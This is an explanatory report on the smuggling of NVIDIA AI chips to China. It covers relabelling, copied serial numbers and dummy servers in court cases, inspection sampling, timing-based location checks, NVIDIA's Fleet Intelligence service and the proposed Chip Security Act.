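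On 12 May 2025, an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey and watched two men covering or replacing NVIDIA's labels. The new labels had the brand name "SANDKYAN", and investigators found no sign that such a company existed. When the agent asked why the labels had to change, one of the men said it was for "export purposes". The next day the boxes had new labels too, describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan, with invented model numbers and new serial numbers. Somebody had also put fresh tape over the boxes' tamper-evident tape.

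A shipping company in New York had filed export declarations for "adapters" since March, stating that they needed no licence and were going to an air freight facility near Toronto. Agents concluded that at least one of these shipments, 23 pieces described as "Sandkyan Adapter Group", had consisted of NVIDIA GPUs that went to Hong Kong.

A serial number would have done little to stop these exports. The number on the new label would not have been in any register of AI chips, but nobody would expect an adapter to be in one. To detect the export, a customs officer would have had to open the box and recognise a GPU baseboard.

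Serial numbers could have helped a great deal after the seizure. BIS detained hardware worth about $30.3 million, including 91 baseboards with eight H200s each. For 23 other NVIDIA baseboards, agents could not determine even the part or model because the labels had been changed. Agents also had few documents to work from. A single invoice, attached to one pallet, named an Australian buyer, and two bills of lading recovered from discarded packaging named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller.

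The numbers stored electronically in the boards had probably survived, since a new sticker does not change them. With the right equipment, agents could have read them and asked NVIDIA which server maker or distributor had received each board. This would have been a more reliable way to find the sellers than searching the rubbish, but Fox does not mention such a check.

The alleged smugglers themselves did not rely on labels. They believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods and agreed to pay him $1 million to return them, but insisted on an inspection first. Six inspectors opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory and photographs of the relabelled baseboards. This check was more thorough than the one the manufacturer's auditor allegedly carried out for Company-1.

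The complaint also describes a separate shipment of 85 A100s, stored at the office of Yuan's company. A contact in China asked an employee to cut off the NVIDIA labels and stick on false ones. The employee, who was already cooperating with investigators, told them he understood that Yuan had agreed to remove the labels but vetoed the replacements because they would look suspicious. The employee removed the original labels and gave them to the agents. When agents found the GPUs at another warehouse, the pallet had false labels after all, describing them as "contactor controllers". The papers listed a company in Germany as the recipient and, a few days later, one in Taiwan.

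Agents found these GPUs because they had an informant and followed the shipment. Serial numbers could at most have confirmed that the 85 GPUs on the pallet were the ones that had left the office.

### Copied numbers

Smugglers were reportedly copying serial numbers well before the Super Micro indictment. Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up* cites a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information, which relied on an unnamed person close to Super Micro. According to that person, smugglers who expected an inspection duplicated the serial numbers of genuine Super Micro servers and attached them to other servers.

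Some also changed the serial numbers that the servers' operating systems reported, according to Business Reporter, which cites the same article. An inspector who checked the sticker against the number on a screen would then have seen the same false number in both places.

One anonymous source is not strong evidence of how common these methods were, but the later indictment makes the account of copied labels more believable.

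An inspector could detect a copied serial number by finding it on two servers, but is likely to see only one of them, because the original is in a Chinese data centre that American officials cannot visit and the copy is in a warehouse that they can visit. The inspector could determine which server they were looking at only with a check that depends on a secret inside the chip, such as attestation.

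### Records that stop at the reseller

A genuine serial number on genuine hardware is of little use if the records end with the first sale. In May 2026, authorities in Taiwan arrested three suspects and seized 50 Supermicro servers. Supermicro (2026) states that it sold the servers to an authorised reseller after a strict review, and that the suspects then acquired them by deception. The company presents the case as an example of the difficulties that arise when products pass through several later owners outside its control.

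Super Micro has an interest in saying that the problem arose later in the supply chain, but its description is plausible. The company's records could lead investigators to the reseller, who would have to name the next buyer, and so on. A register of every transfer would have shortened this search, but it would not have revealed the deception in advance if the suspects had given the reseller a believable company name.

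NVIDIA's sales records have the same limitation and often end one sale earlier, because NVIDIA sells many of its chips to server makers. When the Commerce Department wanted to know how NVIDIA products had reached China, NVIDIA reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA presumably would not have needed to ask if its own records had shown who had the servers.

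A letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, argues that if NVIDIA could not detect the diversion alleged in the Super Micro case, it could hardly police the use of chips it shipped directly to China. The letter adds that a company cannot escape liability by avoiding bad news about its customers. The criticism of NVIDIA's effort is fair, since a seller can ask for better evidence than a photograph. But NVIDIA's serial numbers would have led only to Super Micro, where two of the alleged conspirators worked.

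In other cases the false information was in the documents. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026, reportedly including a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). They allegedly helped forge documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers. A forged declaration can list every serial number correctly and still give a false destination. Serial numbers would help if an official compared the declaration with a later sighting of the same servers, or with another declaration that listed a different destination for them.

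Serial numbers are least useful before a sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly tried to obtain chips worth millions of dollars from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The seller had to decide whether to trust its customers, and it could not have learned from anything printed on a chip where they meant to send the goods.

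### A correct number in the wrong place

A register could have been correct when Company-1 received the Super Micro servers but wrong once they left for China, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS described.

The problem is worse when chips are diverted quickly. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers went to China within about three weeks in the spring of 2025. The audit for which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers took place in August, roughly three months later, so even an honest auditor with a perfect list would have arrived too late to recover the hardware. Some register proposals would prompt owners for an update at a yearly renewal, which could leave a gap of many months.

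A photograph of a serial number shows that the label existed when someone took the photograph, but that may have been months ago and in another building. Sun would have had a harder task if the auditor had demanded a video call and chosen which servers to switch on. Electronic checks of a chip's location could further shorten the interval between checks, because an official could repeat them daily without travelling.

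### How many servers to switch on

Suppose 25% of the servers in a warehouse are dummies with genuine labels. An inspector could read every label and still not detect the dummies, because all the serial numbers are on the seller's list.

Switching on 20 servers chosen at random would almost certainly expose the fraud. Each server has a 75% chance of being real, so the chance that all 20 are real is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. The chance of finding at least one dummy is the remainder:

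1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup> ≈ 99.7%

The inspector would typically find about five. If a share *p* of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests *n* servers, the chance of finding at least one dummy is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A careful smuggler would keep the share of dummies low. If 2% of the servers were dummies, 20 tests would find one only about a third of the time, and the inspector would need about 150 tests for a 95% chance.

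| Share of dummies | Chance of finding one in 20 tests | Chance of finding one in 150 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | Almost 100% | 11 |
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 99.95% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 78% | 299 |

The size of the warehouse makes little difference to these figures. If 40 of 2,000 servers were dummies, 150 tests would find at least one about 96% of the time instead of 95%, because the inspector never tests the same server twice. But the same percentage means more missing hardware at a larger site. In a data centre with 20,000 servers, 2% is 400 servers, or 3,200 GPUs if each has eight. To have a 95% chance of noticing that just 40 were missing, the inspector would have to test more than 1,400 servers. Governments should therefore decide how many missing chips they could tolerate before setting the sample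 size.

If all 150 tested servers work, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than about 2% of the servers are dummies, but not that there are none. If five out of 20 fail, the true share of dummies could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. That is enough to prove that something is wrong, and the sensible response would be to test every server.

These inspections work only if the inspector chooses which servers to check. An owner with just 20 real servers could pass every visit if allowed to pick the sample. The inspector should bring a list of serial numbers, draw some at random on arrival and watch the staff fetch the matching servers. Owners with several sites could also move the same servers from one to the next, so inspecting all the sites on the same day would be safer.

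Switching a server on is only a basic test. A smuggler could replace an eight-GPU H200 server with a working machine that contained older, cheaper processors, and alter the software to report the right model and serial number. To detect the swap, an inspector would need to get a signed response from the GPU itself or open the case and examine the boards. Opening the case is also quicker in a warehouse without suitable power, since the inspector can see immediately if it is empty.

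If all the real servers in the Super Micro case had gone to China, as prosecutors say, every server in the warehouse was a dummy, and testing one would have been enough without a larger statistical sample.

### How much hardware is smuggled

Smuggling is hard to measure because successful shipments go undetected. The letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites a Financial Times estimate that smugglers moved at least $1 billion worth of processors in three months. The estimate has no upper limit, and the letter does not explain how the newspaper arrived at it.

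At the 2023 prices of $10,000 to $40,000 for an A100 or H100, $1 billion would buy roughly 25,000 to 100,000 chips. The real number could be lower if smugglers charged more than the normal price or if the total included whole servers. It could be higher if many of the chips were older models, such as the 85 A100s in the Texas complaint, which were worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each.

Smuggling seems to come in bursts, so multiplying the figure by four would give an unreliable yearly total. The alleged diversion of $510 million worth of Super Micro servers took only about three weeks. At an assumed round price of $400,000 per eight-GPU server, that is 1,275 servers, or 10,200 GPUs.

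Court cases provide a separate minimum, but they cover only the schemes that investigators discovered. Besides the Super Micro servers, the Texas complaint describes a Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025 and allegedly sent them to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia. Adding these figures to the Financial Times estimate could count the same shipments twice.

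Better estimates would require comparing identifiers, as described for ownership registers. Officials could ask sellers for the serial numbers of chips delivered to a region, check for a random sample of them at the buyers' sites and calculate how many were missing. If 30 of 300 sampled chips could not be found, about 10% of the deliveries would be unaccounted for. Some of those chips might be in repair or storage, so this would still not show how many had been smuggled.

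### What investigators can do with serial numbers

Serial numbers are most useful once someone has found suspicious hardware. The clearest public example is the NVL72 rack in Shanghai that Bloomberg traced to Gigabyte. Police with a court order could also have demanded the sales record.

The 50 servers in Taiwan may be another example. Super Micro knew it had sold them to an authorised reseller. The obvious way to establish that would be to check their serial numbers against its sales records, but the company has not explained how it made the match. In the Texas case, investigators used purchase and shipping records to trace the 85 A100s back to a retailer in Massachusetts, so a sale can be traced without serial numbers if enough paperwork survives.

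Manufacturers can also refuse to service diverted hardware. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that unlawful diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" and that it provides no service or support for such systems. It can apply that policy only to servers it knows were diverted, and it has not said how it identifies them. Serial numbers would make identifying them practical. If a server was sold to a company in Malaysia and a warranty claim for it later came from Shanghai, the manufacturer could reject the claim and report the number.

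Smuggled hardware keeps some of its value even if the manufacturer refuses to service it, because the owner can use an independent repair shop or buy a few extra servers for spare parts. A buyer who expects no warranty also has no reason to give the manufacturer the serial number, so checking serial numbers at service requests will mostly catch people who do not know their hardware was smuggled.

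Exposing duplicates would require the least new technology. Inspectors, repairers and resellers could record each chip's serial number, the date and the place in a shared log, and a computer could flag any number that appeared in two places within an impossibly short time. This would detect careless copying, such as one genuine label reproduced on 50 dummies, but not a single copy whose original never appeared again. The reports of duplicated Super Micro numbers came from a person who knew about the practice, which suggests the sellers may not have been detecting it from their own records.

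## Checking where a registered chip is

A chip can leave its registered address without a sale or a change of owner, so somebody has to check its location repeatedly. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips. According to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, he thought this probably happened far down the supply chain, through "our customer's customer's customer".

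If inspectors visit once a year, a diverted chip will have been missing for six months on average when they notice. A daily check would reduce that to half a day. Officials can count chips on site, rely on regular statements from operators, or measure the chips' location electronically.

### Visits, video calls and operators' statements

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports because they require so much labour. BIS is short of money and has outdated technology.

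Inspectors also need to know what should be in the building. BIS can tell from export filings how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Inspectors can also be misled about who they are meeting. Avellar and Grunewald note that a defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that operators submit the names and credentials of their representatives beforehand.

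A live video call is cheaper. The inspector tells staff which rack to open, or asks them to hold up a code, so that they cannot play an old recording. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as only moderately effective, and generated video is a growing threat to it. Cameras that sign their footage with a stored key would help, as would placing each camera in view of another.

Their most unusual proposal is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A smuggler might be able to fly one selected chip back from Shenzhen in time, so requesting 50 chips would work better than requesting one. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas.

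Statements by operators cost the government least. BIS already requires data centres with Validated End User status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This status lets them receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A large cloud company has good reason to report truthfully, because it could lose its status and its supply of chips if it lied. A shell company has much less to lose, and the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case would presumably have signed a false statement. Regular statements therefore suit operators that governments already have reason to trust, with occasional visits to encourage careful reporting.

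### Timing a signed answer

Electronic measurement can be much more frequent. It times a chip's response to an attestation request, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Attestation alone cannot reveal that somebody forwarded the request to a chip in another country.

1. The verifier chooses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place near the chip's registered address.
2. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
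3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, and the verifier keeps the shortest time, since busy networks can only add delay.
6. The verifier converts that time into a maximum distance and compares it with the register.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the signal can travel at most 200*t* km in total. Half of that is the outward journey, so:

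maximum distance = 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

A chip that answers in 6 ms is therefore within 600 km of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If the maker can guarantee that no chip of this model signs in less than 4 ms, the verifier can subtract 4 ms, and the limit falls to 200 km.

The fibre figure is based on a signal travelling through glass. A smuggler could build a microwave link, which sends signals through the air at almost the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who wants to account for this should use 150*t* instead of 100*t*.

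| Shortest round trip | Chip is within (fibre) | Chip is within (any signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | 75 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could have helped detect the smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre and then sent them to China. Answers might have reached it in 2 ms while the chips were in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so after the move they would have taken at least 25 ms over fibre, or about 17 ms over an ideal radio link. The verifier would have noticed at the next check that the answers were slower or had stopped.

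The method needs little equipment, but published cost estimates differ, even between two papers that cite the same 2024 report by Brass and Aarne. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years, with "several dozen" landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give up to $1 million for firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher estimate is small compared with NVIDIA's profits.

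Satellite positioning can fail if somebody feeds a GPS receiver false signals, and a receiver inside a data centre might get no signal at all. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that authenticated services, such as Europe's Galileo OS-NMA, may resist such spoofing better. Even so, a chip with a satellite receiver would report its own position, as an aircraft's transponder does, whereas in a timing check an outsider makes the measurement.

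### A data centre near a border

Timing works well when the forbidden country is far away. But if a data centre is 50 km from that country's border, a landmark next door to the data centre must receive an answer in less than 0.5 ms to show that the chip has not crossed. An answer in 1 ms shows only that the chip is within 100 km of the landmark, an area that extends well over the border.

Moving the landmark does not increase the 0.5 ms margin. If the landmark is 150 km inland of the data centre, a signal needs at least 1.5 ms to reach the data centre and return. The border is then 200 km from the landmark, so a response that takes 2 ms or more could come from a chip across the border.

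Adding landmarks cannot rule out the nearest point across the border if each measurement includes at least 0.5 ms of unexplained delay. That point is within 50 km of the data centre, so it is at most 50 km further from any landmark than the data centre is. The unexplained delay makes every circle large enough to include it.

The delay itself has to be reduced, mostly by using a landmark with a short, direct connection to the chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a very close landmark can potentially locate a device very precisely. The landmark could be another secure chip, but it would then probably be in the owner's building, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had moved it along with the accelerators.

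Some countries are too close together for timing over ordinary networks to reliably show which one a chip is in. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, are separated by only a narrow strait. This may not matter to an official worried about China, but if the register must list the right country, someone would have to inspect the chip.

### The H100 prototype and other tests

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype of a rudimentary timing check on NVIDIA's H100, but don't give its design or precision. Their report supports the claim that existing chips can take part in such an exchange, but a regulator can't use it to estimate the size of the circle within which a chip could be located.

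NVIDIA has also demonstrated its own version to selected audiences. The software uses the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story. An NVIDIA official compared its precision to that of other internet-based location services. That is probably precise enough to identify a country in many cases, but the comparison is not a measured error in kilometres.

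*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports results from a somewhat different test. The researchers timed round trips between a rented cloud machine with a GPU and servers at known places around the world, then drew a circle around each server. The area where the circles overlapped included the machine's true site and excluded 9 of 11 decoy data centres.

One of the 169 servers that responded seemed to be less than a millisecond away, but its registered location was much too distant for that and was apparently wrong. The researchers looked for the location that agreed with the most measurements and discarded this one as an outlier. If they had trusted it, the tiny circle it produced around the registered location would have excluded the true site.

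The test timed responses from the rented machine rather than signed answers from its GPU, so it supports only the geometry of estimating location from response times. Evidence that existing hardware could be used comes from the H100 prototype. A regulator would want a trial that timed signed answers from GPUs at many sites, with a team trying to cheat.

### Forwarded, delayed and accelerated signals

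Location methods meant for computers with honest operators are a poor starting point for checking where a registered chip is. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) points out that traditional timing methods are designed to reduce noise and are very vulnerable to people who deliberately break the protocol.

A smuggler could try to cheat by placing a small computer near the landmark as a relay while keeping the accelerator in China. The relay lacks the device key, so it has to forward each random number to China and wait for the signature, which lengthens the measured response time. It could answer quickly only if the smuggler extracted the key and copied it into the relay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

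A smuggler can also delay a chip's answers, which makes the chip look further away but never closer. This helps the smuggler only if the verifier excuses slow answers. Suppose a Malaysian data centre with a bad connection regularly answers in 30 ms, and the verifier comes to accept that as normal. A chip in Shenzhen could then pass by answering in 30 ms too. The verifier should treat a slow answer as no evidence of location and require the operator to improve the connection or accept another kind of check.

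Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats could shorten the delay by using "dark fibre", spare cables that a company can lease for itself. This could fool a verifier who calculates distance from normal internet speeds, but not one who uses the physical limit on signal speed. Suppose a chip is 1,000 km away and its answer would normally take 20 ms over the public internet, but a private line cuts this to 10 ms. The first verifier would wrongly place the chip 500 km away, while the second would correctly conclude only that it was within 1,000 km. The drawback of using the physical limit is that it gives larger circles.

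Attackers could also target the landmarks, since anyone who controls one can report false times. *BFT-PoLoc* proposes signing the timing messages and combining measurements in a way that still works when a large fraction of the participants lie. Having different organisations run the landmarks would also help. If NVIDIA ran them all, as it does in its own system, a foreign government would have to trust NVIDIA's clocks as well as its certificates.

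### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's own product for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, began as a tool for managing data centres. In December 2025, NVIDIA described it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) announced its general release on 11 May 2026, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reports that it is free.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a token from NVIDIA. The agent collects the data NVIDIA lists (power use, temperature, utilisation, memory, errors, drivers and network activity) and sends it to a cloud service. Operators can see their machines on a dashboard and download an inventory. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting.

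The agent uses NVIDIA's attestation software to tie these data to particular chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, the service can list an H100 or H200 without proving its identity, even though these Hopper chips have device keys. That would be a serious gap, since several smuggling cases involve H100s and H200s.

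It is also unclear how much of the location information comes from measurement. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells operators to put machines into "compute zones", such as data centres, states or countries. A new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the operator chooses a zone, and the guide describes no timing check. A zone is therefore only the operator's statement, and a dishonest operator could assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called "Kuala Lumpur". The timing feature that Reuters described would be better evidence. An auditor who receives a Fleet Intelligence report should ask whether the location came from the operator's choice of zone or from the timing feature.

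The agent can also write its data to local files instead of sending them, according to NVIDIA's repository page. This is convenient for isolated networks, but it leaves no network round-trip time to measure.

In 2026, NVIDIA began pressuring customers to enrol. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, who get preferred access to chips. The software remained voluntary for others, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

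On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. NVIDIA describes the software as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it will continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

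The requirement does not mention universities, ordinary companies with their own servers, or large general-purpose clouds. The announcement also does not explain whether "non-US" refers to the provider's headquarters or its data centre, so a Chinese-owned firm registered in California, such as RiCloud AI, might fall outside the requirement on one reading. NVIDIA has given no start date and has not explained how audits will establish location, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties.

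The coverage is also modest, since Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Still, the announcement is a considerable change for a company whose industry group, as Eastland reports, had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

### Back doors and new security holes

China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether its chips contain back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to get around their security. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Nellis and Martina) links the summons to American calls for location verification. NVIDIA strongly denied that its chips have back doors, and software experts have said it could add location checks without weakening its products.

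The experts' claim is plausible for a simple timing check, because the chip only has to sign a random number. It does not need to accept commands, open files or show what it is computing. NVIDIA also states that its monitoring software can read data but cannot change the GPU's settings or operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that NVIDIA could not switch off a smuggled GPU it found through the service.

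Foreign customers can still object to the data the software collects. Data on utilisation and power use may reveal when a company is training a large model, and the service sends them to an American firm. Customers agree to this surveillance by contract, but a Chinese or European buyer may dislike it as much as a back door. A location check doesn't need these data, so a regulator could require the signed timing exchange and leave the monitoring optional.

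*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version that could reveal even less. The chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and measures the delay. It then issues a signed statement that it is in a permitted area, without giving its position. This protects the owner's privacy, but the verifier has to trust the chip's clock and software as well as its key, and current chips might not be secure enough for that.

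Accidental vulnerabilities are the more realistic security risk. Any program that handles messages from a network can have faults, and a fault in firmware shared by many thousands of accelerators could affect all of them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the location function only a limited interface with the rest of the chip. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can look for faults in it. They can also modify it, which is another reason for auditors to rely on signatures rather than the agent's reports.

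*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing and testing chips with better security would take at least two years. A separate security processor that sits beside an existing chip could be ready in one to two years, with another year for production and installation. But installers would first have to find the existing chips, and smuggled ones are the least likely to be found.

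### When a chip does not answer

A missing answer proves only that the landmark did not receive a valid one. The chip may be in China, but it may also be switched off, broken, in a warehouse or cut off by a damaged cable. It may also still be in use, because a cluster can train a model without an internet connection.

Ordinary failures will cause many alarms. If a verifier checks 100,000 chips every day and 0.1% of them miss the check for innocent reasons, it will get 100 alarms a day, far too many to investigate in person. Most would clear if the verifier kept retrying for a week, but some would remain because hardware breaks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them per year. At that rate, operators would replace about nine of the 100,000 chips each week.

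The pattern of missed responses across chips is more informative than a single alarm. Nine chips that stop responding at nine different sites are probably broken. If 3,200 GPUs at one site stop responding on the same afternoon, a power cut is a good explanation for the first day, but not if they are still not responding three weeks later. The operator should be able to show an inspector the machines or the repair centre's receipts.

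New chips need a deadline for responding to their first timing check, because they cannot be checked until somebody installs them and connects them to a network. If nobody connected the Super Micro servers at the declared data centre before they allegedly went to China, a later check would have had no earlier location to compare with. A rule that every chip must respond within, say, 30 days of delivery would have raised an alarm well before the August audit, though it would not have stopped the shipment.

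Some operators have good reasons to keep chips offline, such as protecting medical records or military work. They could let an inspector bring a portable landmark into the building, or agree to more frequent visits. Declaring a chip offline should not exempt it from further checks, because a smuggler would make the same declaration.

The rules therefore have to say what happens after the deadline. BIS could first ask for an explanation, then for a video call or the return of selected chips, and send inspectors if the answers were poor. It could also withhold further shipments until the operator accounted for the missing hardware. That would give an operator who wanted more chips a reason to answer, which the landmark's signal alone cannot do.

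## What the law requires

An operator has to answer a location check only if a law or contract requires it. In early December 2026, the main American proposal for such a law, the Chip Security Act, was waiting for a final vote in Congress. It would require some kind of check on exported AI chips and let the Commerce Department keep a register of them. The department's newest export rule, in force since 19 November, governs who may receive AI chips and who may rent their computing power. Law firms say it relies on licences and customer checks and does not require a mark, central register or electronic location check.

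### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican congressman, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have added it to that year's defence bill. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga submitted a further revision as an amendment to the next defence bill.

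As of 23 November, the House-passed defence bill contained nothing comparable to a proposed Senate amendment that would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording for several chip bills during November, including the Chip Security Act, in a push to attach them to the final defence bill.

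On 4 December, Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told her that the act had undergone "minimal changes". Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The June text shows how the act is meant to work, but even a minimal change could matter. For example, replacing one "may" with "shall" would make an optional register compulsory.

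### What counts as a check

The original bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year and is much less specific. An exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether somebody has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. The definition of a mechanism includes:

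- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States or another that Commerce considers reliable
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An American company could use the second option only if it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

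*UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office on the committee vote, describes the act as requiring chip manufacturers to implement technical measures against smuggling. Under the June text, a manual check by a person would also qualify. Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could ask a little-known reseller's customer for daily timing checks and an established American cloud company for a signed inventory. It could also accept a yearly audit from everyone, though dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case might pass such an audit.

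Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman does not claim to have legal experience, but the criticism is sound, since a sample proves little if the owner knows when the inspection will happen and which servers will be checked. Commerce could still require short notice and random selection in its regulations.

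The definition of diversion makes electronic checks easier, because the mechanism would only have to rule out countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce named. An owner who moves chips from Singapore to Malaysia without permission may break a licence condition, but neither country is under such an embargo. Measuring signal timing over ordinary networks cannot reliably tell the two countries apart, but the mechanism would not have to do so unless Commerce named one of them.

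### When the duties would start

Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, the June text would produce this timetable:

1. By 29 July 2027, Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
2. By 27 September 2027, it publishes draft regulations.
3. By 31 December 2027, it issues the final rule, and exported chips need a mechanism.
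4. By 31 December 2028, it completes a first assessment of stronger mechanisms.
5. Within two years of completing that assessment, it may require them.

Under the 2025 bill, the first requirement would have applied by 29 June 2027. The extra six months allow for consultation, but many more chips could leave the United States in the meantime, and the requirement would not automatically reach chips already abroad. The requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip or makes an "in-country transfer" (in US export law, a change of end user or end use within a foreign country). A chip that stayed with the same operator could go without a mechanism for its whole life.

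The June text also gives Commerce more discretion than the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes as requiring reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so if Commerce recommended modest checks, it would have to impose only modest checks.

A failed check might not have to be reported. The 2025 bill required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to another place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Under the June text, the final rule "may" include a duty to report. That duty could begin earlier than under the 2025 bill, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and a reasonable time for repairs has passed. Commerce would then learn about chips that had stopped responding before anyone found evidence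 of smuggling.

### The power to keep a register

Both versions allow Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of them, and demand the information it needs for that record. The record must include each chip's location and current end user. Commerce could therefore set up most of the register researchers have proposed without another law, but neither version requires it to.

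The record does not have to include ownership, although Commerce may verify it. In the earlier example of a finance vehicle that leases chips to a Singapore cloud firm, the record would have to name the cloud firm but could omit the finance vehicle and both controlling parents. The operator's name is more useful for export control, but Commerce would still need to add the parent companies to notice that a customer such as RiCloud AI had a Chinese owner.

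The June text widens the group that must supply information. In 2025, only holders of export licences or other authorisations had to do so. The new list covers anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. That would let Commerce question a reseller or warehouse that had never applied for a licence. Many records now end at such businesses.

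No clause of the act requires chips to be marked, although Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, says exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text doesn't mention a serial number or a device key. But Commerce would need some identifier to keep a record of "each" chip, so it would have to choose one of the several numbers that a modern accelerator carries.

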